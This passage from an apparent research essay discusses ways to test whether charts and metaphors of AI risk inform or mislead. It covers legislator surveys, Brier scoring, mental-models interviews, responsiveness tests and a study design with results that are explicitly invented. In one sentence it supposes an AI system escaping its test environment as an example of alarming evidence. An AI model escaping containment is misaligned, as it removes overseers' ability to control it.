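| All those in Kertzer's analysis | 162 | 12% |
| After dropping some and combining others | 90 | 23% |
| Those with a clear effect on the public | 28 | 43% |
| Those with a clear effect on elites | 30 | 63% |

The last two rows probably exaggerate the difference between the groups. Many of the studies included few elites, and in a small group an effect has to look large to be statistically significant. Selecting the significant effects therefore also selects those that chance has inflated. The figures also don't show which group responded more strongly.

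The two groups were more alike in their starting opinions. Among people not given the message or scenario being tested, elites' answers correlated closely with the public's (0.87). In five experiments, Bram also found that local politicians, state legislators and members of the public were similarly willing to entrench their own party's power when they had the chance.

So an experiment on the public is a reasonable first test of a picture meant for officials, but it can't replace testing it on them. A public experiment is probably a better guide to whether officials will misread a chart than to whether they will change their position, because a legislator has more to lose from changing position than an ordinary person. The studies that Kertzer combined did not test this distinction.

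### What officials think about AI

Legislators can agree that AI is risky and still disagree about what to do. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) reports a survey of state legislators that began in December 2021 as a follow-up to the email experiment. Everyone answered the same questions, so the survey does not test the effect of any message. Only 129 of the 7,355 legislators contacted (about 2%) took part, and they may have been unusually interested in AI.

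| Opinion | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Formal government regulation is better than lighter oversight | 67% | 38% |
| The risks of police use of AI outweigh the benefits | 51% | 18% |
| The risks of autonomous weapons outweigh the benefits | 65% | 29% |

The parties were almost equally worried about AI in general but far apart on regulation.

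How supporters describe a problem may also affect legislators' votes more than their clicks. In 2019, supporters of an Idaho bill on software that assesses defendants before trial met opposition when they argued that the software could be racially biased. They then argued that the public should be able to inspect the software, and dropped a requirement to show that it was free of bias. The bill passed unanimously. Because the bill changed along with the argument, it's unclear from this case how much the new argument contributed. But the case suggests why legislators of both parties might open an email about ethics and later vote differently on the subject.

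Officials may also start with different mental models of AI than their constituents do. *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 1,100 local Canadian politicians and 5,510 of their constituents, and found that the two groups differed systematically in how they thought AI would affect companies, consumers and workers. An analogy that corrects a common mistake among the public may therefore be less useful to politicians if they make a different mistake.

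No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have randomly assigned officials to different explanations of AI risk. Even surveys of their views on AI are rare. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), which covers 2022 and 2023, identified only one earlier study of American policymakers' opinions on AI. Yet officials regularly hear comparisons with nuclear weapons and see demonstrations of what AI can do. Pluribus News' *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers* reports that CivAI has presented to federal standards staff, police officials and a group of state lawmakers studying AI regulation. Nobody seems to have measured what viewers learn from such demonstrations.

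Officials may also be influenced by what the public talks about. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) compared roughly five million tweets about AI by the public with tweets by members of Congress between 2017 and early 2021. Public attention to AI tended to come before attention from Congress. But the public's choice of topic seemed to influence Congress only when people discussed AI's economic effects, not its ethical ones. Even the economic link may be partly a coincidence of timing, since both groups follow the same news and members of Congress may take longer to comment on it.

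## How to measure whether a picture of AI risk informs or misleads

Nobody knows how dangerous AI is, so researchers can't score a person's level of worry as right or wrong. The Harvard survey, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compared the audience's answers with a 2023 survey of AI researchers, but matching those researchers' answers would make the audience accurate only if the answers were right.

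We can't learn the right level of worry from the people who are best at short-term forecasting either. In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters (people known for unusually accurate predictions) forecast events ranging from the price of green hydrogen to human extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions that now have answers. People who did better on those questions didn't give consistently higher or lower estimates of the long-term risks.

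Researchers can still check whether people know what a chart's axes mean, whether they draw the false inferences a metaphor suggests, and whether they can apply what they learned to a new case. They can also score people's forecasts of events in the next few months and test whether people's worry depends on the facts they see.

### Scoring answers and forecasts

To be misled is to be confident of something false, so a test should ask people how sure they are. The usual way to score such answers is the Brier score, which *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on an AI forecasting system, defines as

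Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability a person gives to a statement, and o is 1 if the statement turns out true and 0 if it doesn't. A score of 0 is perfect, and 1 is the worst. An example of a false statement is that a company can take back a model's weights after publishing them.

| Probability that the statement is true | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.49 |
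| 90% | 0.81 |

On a true-or-false question, the last two people would be equally wrong. The Brier score penalises the more confident one more, and both do worse than the person who admits to not knowing. If a group's average score over many statements is above 0.25, its members would have done better to answer 50% every time.

Exaggerating worsens a person's expected score. Someone who believes a statement is 70% likely to be true, and answers p, can expect a score of 0.7 × (1 − p)² + 0.3 × p², where lower is better. That comes to 0.21 if they answer 70%, 0.25 if they hedge at 50% and 0.30 if they exaggerate to 100%.

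Forecasts work the same way, except that researchers have to wait for the answer. Suppose they ask whether the record on METR's chart will double within six months. People who read a plain description say 60%, and people who saw the chart say 80%. If the record doubles, the chart group's squared error is 0.04 and the other group's is 0.16. If it doesn't, the errors are 0.64 and 0.36. The comparison depends on a single event, and recruiting ten thousand more people would not change that. A picture that makes everyone expect rapid progress will look informative whenever progress happens to be rapid. Researchers can address this by asking many questions, including some about things the picture gives no reason to expect.

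Any improvement in forecasts will probably be small, because one picture is unlikely to close much of the gap between the general public and superforecasters. *Foresight Arena* (2026) lists published scores from a forecasting benchmark on which the public averaged 0.121 and superforecasters 0.096 (lower is better). Forecasts about AI may have more room to improve, because even skilled forecasters have done badly on them. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened on four AI benchmarks, and experts gave 24.6%.

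Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. A chart could therefore improve people's forecasts just by getting them to extend the line. Researchers should compare the chart group's scores with the scores from that rule. If they match, people have probably learned the trend but not when to doubt it.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends frequent forecasting tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away. Some suitable questions already exist. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues complain that public debates about AI rarely produce forecasts precise enough to be proved wrong, and they collect such forecasts every month from 339 experts. The panel's spring survey asked experts, superforecasters and members of the public to predict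 METR's time horizons, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Anyone testing the chart could ask the same question and compare the answers.

A forecasting question also needs an agreed way to settle it. In March 2026 Cotra guessed that the true time horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year, but doubted that METR could build tasks long enough to measure it. Between METR's May notice and its November update, nobody could have settled even a question about a 24-hour horizon.

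### Finding out what people already believe

People don't always draw the false inferences that a picture suggests. The mental-models method, which Morgan and colleagues developed for communicating risks, therefore starts by asking people what they believe. *The Pesticide Risk Beliefs Inventory* contrasts this method with older approaches, which assumed that the audience knew nothing beforehand and needed only numbers.

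*New perspectives for motivating better decisions in older adults* describes a procedure for designing and testing messages. Researchers consult the scientific literature to establish what a good decision depends on, then use interviews and surveys to learn how people decide. They design a message to address the weaknesses they find, and test whether people understand it and make choices that suit them better. They often draw the experts' knowledge as a map with arrows from causes to effects. For *Communicating Arsenic's Risks*, for example, researchers set out to compare experts' account of how arsenic reaches people through food and water with what residents believed, and used the experts' account to build a public website.

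The interviews come before any multiple-choice questions, because a list of options can give people ideas they didn't have. *How Dutch orthopedic healthcare professionals perceive antibiotic resistance* surveyed people who had too little time for interviews, so it sent them open questions first and multiple-choice questions afterward.

A few interviews can reveal the most common beliefs. *Creating Effective, Evidence-Based Video Communication of Public Health Science (COVCOM Study)* cites a recommendation to talk to about 10 to 15 people who differ from one another. If one person in five holds a belief, the chance that it comes up in at least one of 12 interviews is 1 − 0.8¹², or 93%, assuming that everyone who holds it mentions it. For a belief held by one person in twenty, the chance is only 46%. A survey can then measure how common each belief is.

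For AI, part of the experts' map might run from a company publishing a model's weights, to strangers copying them, to someone removing the safeguards, to harm. A person who thinks of AI as a warhead might instead describe a government storing it, a leader ordering its use, and an attack. This account leaves out the link from copying to harm and adds an order that the harm doesn't require. Each difference could become a test question.

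The method is harder to use for AI than for arsenic because experts disagree about much of the map. But even experts who think extinction likely and those who think it absurd can agree that nobody can take back model weights once they are published. Researchers can score people on the arrows that both camps accept. For disputed arrows, they can ask people whether experts agree, and give credit for knowing that experts don't.

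### Whether worry follows the facts

Worry can't be right or wrong by itself, but it should depend on the evidence. Someone who learns that an AI system escaped its test environment has more reason to worry than someone who learns that it failed every attempt. This suggests a responsiveness test, in which researchers show the same picture to two groups, one with facts that imply high danger and the other with facts that imply low danger. Two more groups read those facts in plain text. If W is a group's average worry, then

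responsiveness = (W with picture, high danger − W with picture, low danger) − (W with text, high danger − W with text, low danger)

Each bracket is a gap in worry, and the formula subtracts the text gap from the picture gap. An informative picture widens the gap, while a merely alarming one raises worry whatever the facts are and so leaves the gap unchanged. The numbers below are invented and use a scale from 1 to 7.

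| Format | High-danger facts | Low-danger facts | Gap | Responsiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 4.6 | 4.0 | 0.6 | – |
| Informative picture | 5.0 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Merely alarming picture | 5.4 | 4.8 | 0.6 | 0 |

An experiment with only the high-danger facts would favour the alarming picture, because that picture raises worry by 0.8 points and the informative one raises it by 0.4. Most of the experiments on pictures have this weakness. For instance, nobody in the lake experiments saw a lake that still froze as often as ever, so we can't tell whether the ice record makes people more sensitive to warming or just more alarmed.

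The facts have to be ones that should change a sensible person's mind, and a frightening fact may not qualify. In METR's pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), experts and superforecasters considered how various test results would change their estimates of the chance of a threefold acceleration in AI progress. If AI did better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, their median estimates would rise to 20.5% and 18% respectively. They would learn little if AI beat people on a particular set of day-long tasks, because many already expected that to happen by 2027. A good experiment could include a third set of facts like this, which sound dramatic but shouldn't change anyone's estimate much, because a picture that makes people react strongly to them isn't helping.

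A wide gap between the two groups' ratings can be misleading, because a chart can make a trivial difference look enormous if its axis starts just below the lowest value. Researchers should therefore also ask people how large the difference is. The rating scale can also make the gap misleadingly small. If people who read the high-danger text already average 6.5 out of 7, an alarming picture can hardly raise their ratings, but it can still raise those of the low-danger group. The gap would shrink, and the picture would seem to make people less sensitive to the facts.

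### Rules for informing people without steering them

A group at Cambridge University has published rules for communicating evidence, which can help people design a picture before testing it. In *Five rules for evidence communication*, Blastland, Freeman and colleagues (2020) wrote that they wanted to help people understand what is known without leading them to a particular decision. The rules, as listed in the mathematics magazine *Plus*, are to inform and not persuade, to offer balance but not false balance, to disclose uncertainties, to state the quality of the evidence, and to inoculate people against misinformation.

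For METR's chart, these rules would mean drawing the error bars, saying how few long tasks the newest estimates rest on, and warning that the hours don't measure how long the AI works. Balance might mean mentioning that AI does worse when people judge its work, but it would not require giving equal space to someone who denies that AI has improved.

Communicators sometimes leave out uncertainty because they fear losing people's trust. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website. When they expressed a figure's uncertainty in numbers, people became less confident in the figure, as they should, but didn't lose trust in its source. This is a good reason to include error bars, although people may need help reading them.

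### Making the comparison fair

The most useful control group reads the same facts in plain text of about the same length. If the control group reads nothing, researchers can't tell whether the picture or the facts had the effect. The plain text must also use words a writer would really choose, because the word "problem" caused trouble in the crime experiments.

Question wording can change the results more than most pictures do. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys. Pew Research Center offered a middle answer, which 37% of people chose, and only 9% were more excited than concerned. Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more good or more harm, and 34% said more good. The questions differ in other ways too, but a researcher who asked one before showing people a picture and the other afterward could mistake the effect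 of the wording for an effect of the picture. Negative views outnumbered positive ones in every survey, so the direction of a result is more reliable than its exact size.

In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) find that researchers who study public opinion on AI make too little use of validated measures, meaning questions that others have checked. The paper also separates what people think from how they feel, since a single question about "concern" may mix the two.

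Careless answers are another problem, especially in online panels that anyone can join. Roser cites one such poll, in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. Pew found 3% with a panel recruited at random. Random assignment spreads careless people evenly across the groups, but they still shrink the measured effect. If a fifth of participants answer without looking, an effect of 0.10 standard deviations falls to about 0.08, and detecting it takes roughly 1.6 times as many people.

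Removing careless people after they have seen the material can also make the groups being compared less alike. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* used reading tests to exclude 25 of the 200 people who read the humanlike text on language models and 38 of the 200 who read the plain one. That difference could be chance, but if the plain text was harder, the people who remained in the two groups may no longer have been alike. Checking attention before showing the material avoids this problem.

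Researchers should also question people again some weeks later, because the effect of a consensus message can vanish within six months. Outside an experiment, people soon hear opposing arguments, so a study could have half the participants read a rebuttal, with some given an accurate one and others a misleading one. People who have understood a picture should change their minds after the accurate rebuttal and resist the misleading one.

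### Showing that a picture has no effect

To support a claim of "no effect," researchers can decide on the smallest effect that would matter, say 0.1 standard deviations. They then check whether the whole range of plausible effects, usually a 90% confidence interval, lies between −0.1 and 0.1. Statisticians call this an equivalence test.

| People in each group | Observed effect | 90% interval | Conclusion |
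|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.02 | −0.14 to 0.18 | Unclear |
| 1,570 | 0.02 | −0.04 to 0.08 | Any effect is smaller than 0.1 |

Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors instead. With either method, the study should include something likely to change people's answers, as the danger articles did in theirs, to show that the questions can detect a change.

### An invented study of METR's chart

METR's chart is a good candidate for such a test because METR has published both the common misreadings and the correct readings. Thompson (2026) calls it the most misunderstood chart in AI and writes that a metric that becomes a meme "gains in popularity what it loses in precision." The study below and all its results are invented.

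The study has 10,990 participants, including three groups of 3,140. The first group sees the chart alone, as it usually appears online. The second sees the chart with a caption explaining whose hours it counts, what the tasks were, how often the AI succeeds and how uncertain the newest points are. The third reads the same information as plain text. The other 1,570 people read an unrelated article. Comparing the captioned chart with the text shows what the picture adds, and comparing the chart with and without its caption shows what the caption adds.

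Everyone then gives a probability that each of these statements is true. Most of the answers follow from METR's explanations of the chart.

| Statement | True? |
|---|---|
| A model with a five-hour horizon takes about five hours to finish a five-hour task | No |
| It succeeds at about half of the test's five-hour tasks | Yes |
| An employee who already knows the project would usually need less than five hours | Yes |
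| Solving 1,000 one-hour maths problems in a row counts as a 1,000-hour task | No |
| A model with a five-hour horizon in software also has one in nursing | No |
| If a translation program succeeds half the time on 20-page texts, it will succeed at least as often on 40-page ones | No |

METR's reason for the fourth answer is that a thousand people could each solve one problem, so the work is a one-hour task done a thousand times. The last statement tests whether participants can apply the idea to a new case, because it concerns pages instead of hours and nobody in the study has read about translation.

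Participants also answer ten forecasting questions that will resolve within six months. Five are about software tasks that a computer can score, and five are about work that a person has to judge. Someone who assumes the chart's trend applies to every kind of work might do well on the software questions and badly on the others.

For the responsiveness test, everyone except those given the unrelated article learns about an imaginary company, in the same format as before. The researchers tell them the data are made up, to avoid deceiving anyone about real AI. In one version, the length of computer break-in that the company's models can complete has grown from ten minutes to 20 hours in three years, while in the other it has stayed at ten minutes. This splits the three large groups into six of 1,570. All six groups rate how worried they would be about the company's next model.

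The predictions are:

| | Unrelated article | Plain text | Chart alone | Chart with caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average Brier score on the statements | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Gap in worry between the two versions, in points out of 7 | – | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Responsiveness | – | – | 0.3 | 0.5 |

If these predictions hold, the chart alone would make people's worry depend more on the facts, because a steep line and a flat one are easy to tell apart. It would also give them a less accurate idea of what the hours mean than people who had never seen it. The caption should correct most of this misunderstanding. If it doesn't, people are probably not reading it, and METR would do better to write the explanation on the axis. Support for a law on AI testing would probably differ little between the formats, since even consensus messages hardly changed support for climate policy.

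The size of the groups comes from a standard formula. To compare two groups and detect a difference of d standard deviations, each needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

people. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual significance threshold of 5%, and the 0.84 to 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. For an effect of 0.1, the answer is about 1,570. Halving the effect would quadruple the number.

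Responsiveness is harder to measure because it combines four averages, each with its own chance error. With 1,570 people in each of the four groups, the study could reliably detect a responsiveness of about 0.14 standard deviations. Detecting 0.1 would require 3,140 people per group. If answers about worry have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, 0.14 standard deviations is about 0.2 points, so the study could detect the predicted 0.3 points. The whole study would be about as large as Hoes and Gilardi's three experiments combined.

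A follow-up a month later would use the same statements. If 70% of people returned, each of the three main groups would still have about 2,200 members, enough to detect a difference of just under 0.09. The researchers would also have to check whether people had dropped out of one group at a higher rate than another.

### The campaigner's objection

Many people who draw pictures of AI risk want to persuade, and they may ask why they should accept a standard written for statisticians. Campaigns against smoking and drunk driving don't aim for neutrality, and few people think they should. Someone who believes AI could kill everyone may add that a crude picture that gets a good law passed is better than an accurate one nobody remembers.

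This is partly right, because a campaigner has no duty to present both sides and may choose which truths to emphasise. The rule "inform, not persuade" suits a government agency or a testing organisation such as METR better than a protest group. The tests described here are less strict than that rule. A picture can frighten people and win their support and still pass, provided that it doesn't leave them more confident in falsehoods and that they would be less afraid if the facts were less alarming.

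The case for a misleading picture also assumes that people won over by a mistake will support the right policy. *Evaluating the Application of the Mental Model Mapping Tool (M-Tool)* cites research in which people's beliefs about the cause of climate change predicted which remedy they preferred. That is a correlation, and the bathtub studies found that support can rise without understanding. Still, people who picture AI as a guarded warhead may support inspections of government sites and see no need for a rule on publishing weights. Their support is also easy to lose, because an opponent only has to point out the mistake.

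A campaigner who is certain of both the danger and the remedy could still decide that using a misleading picture is worth the risk. But people equally certain that AI is harmless could defend their own misleading pictures with the same argument, and the audience couldn't tell which side was right.
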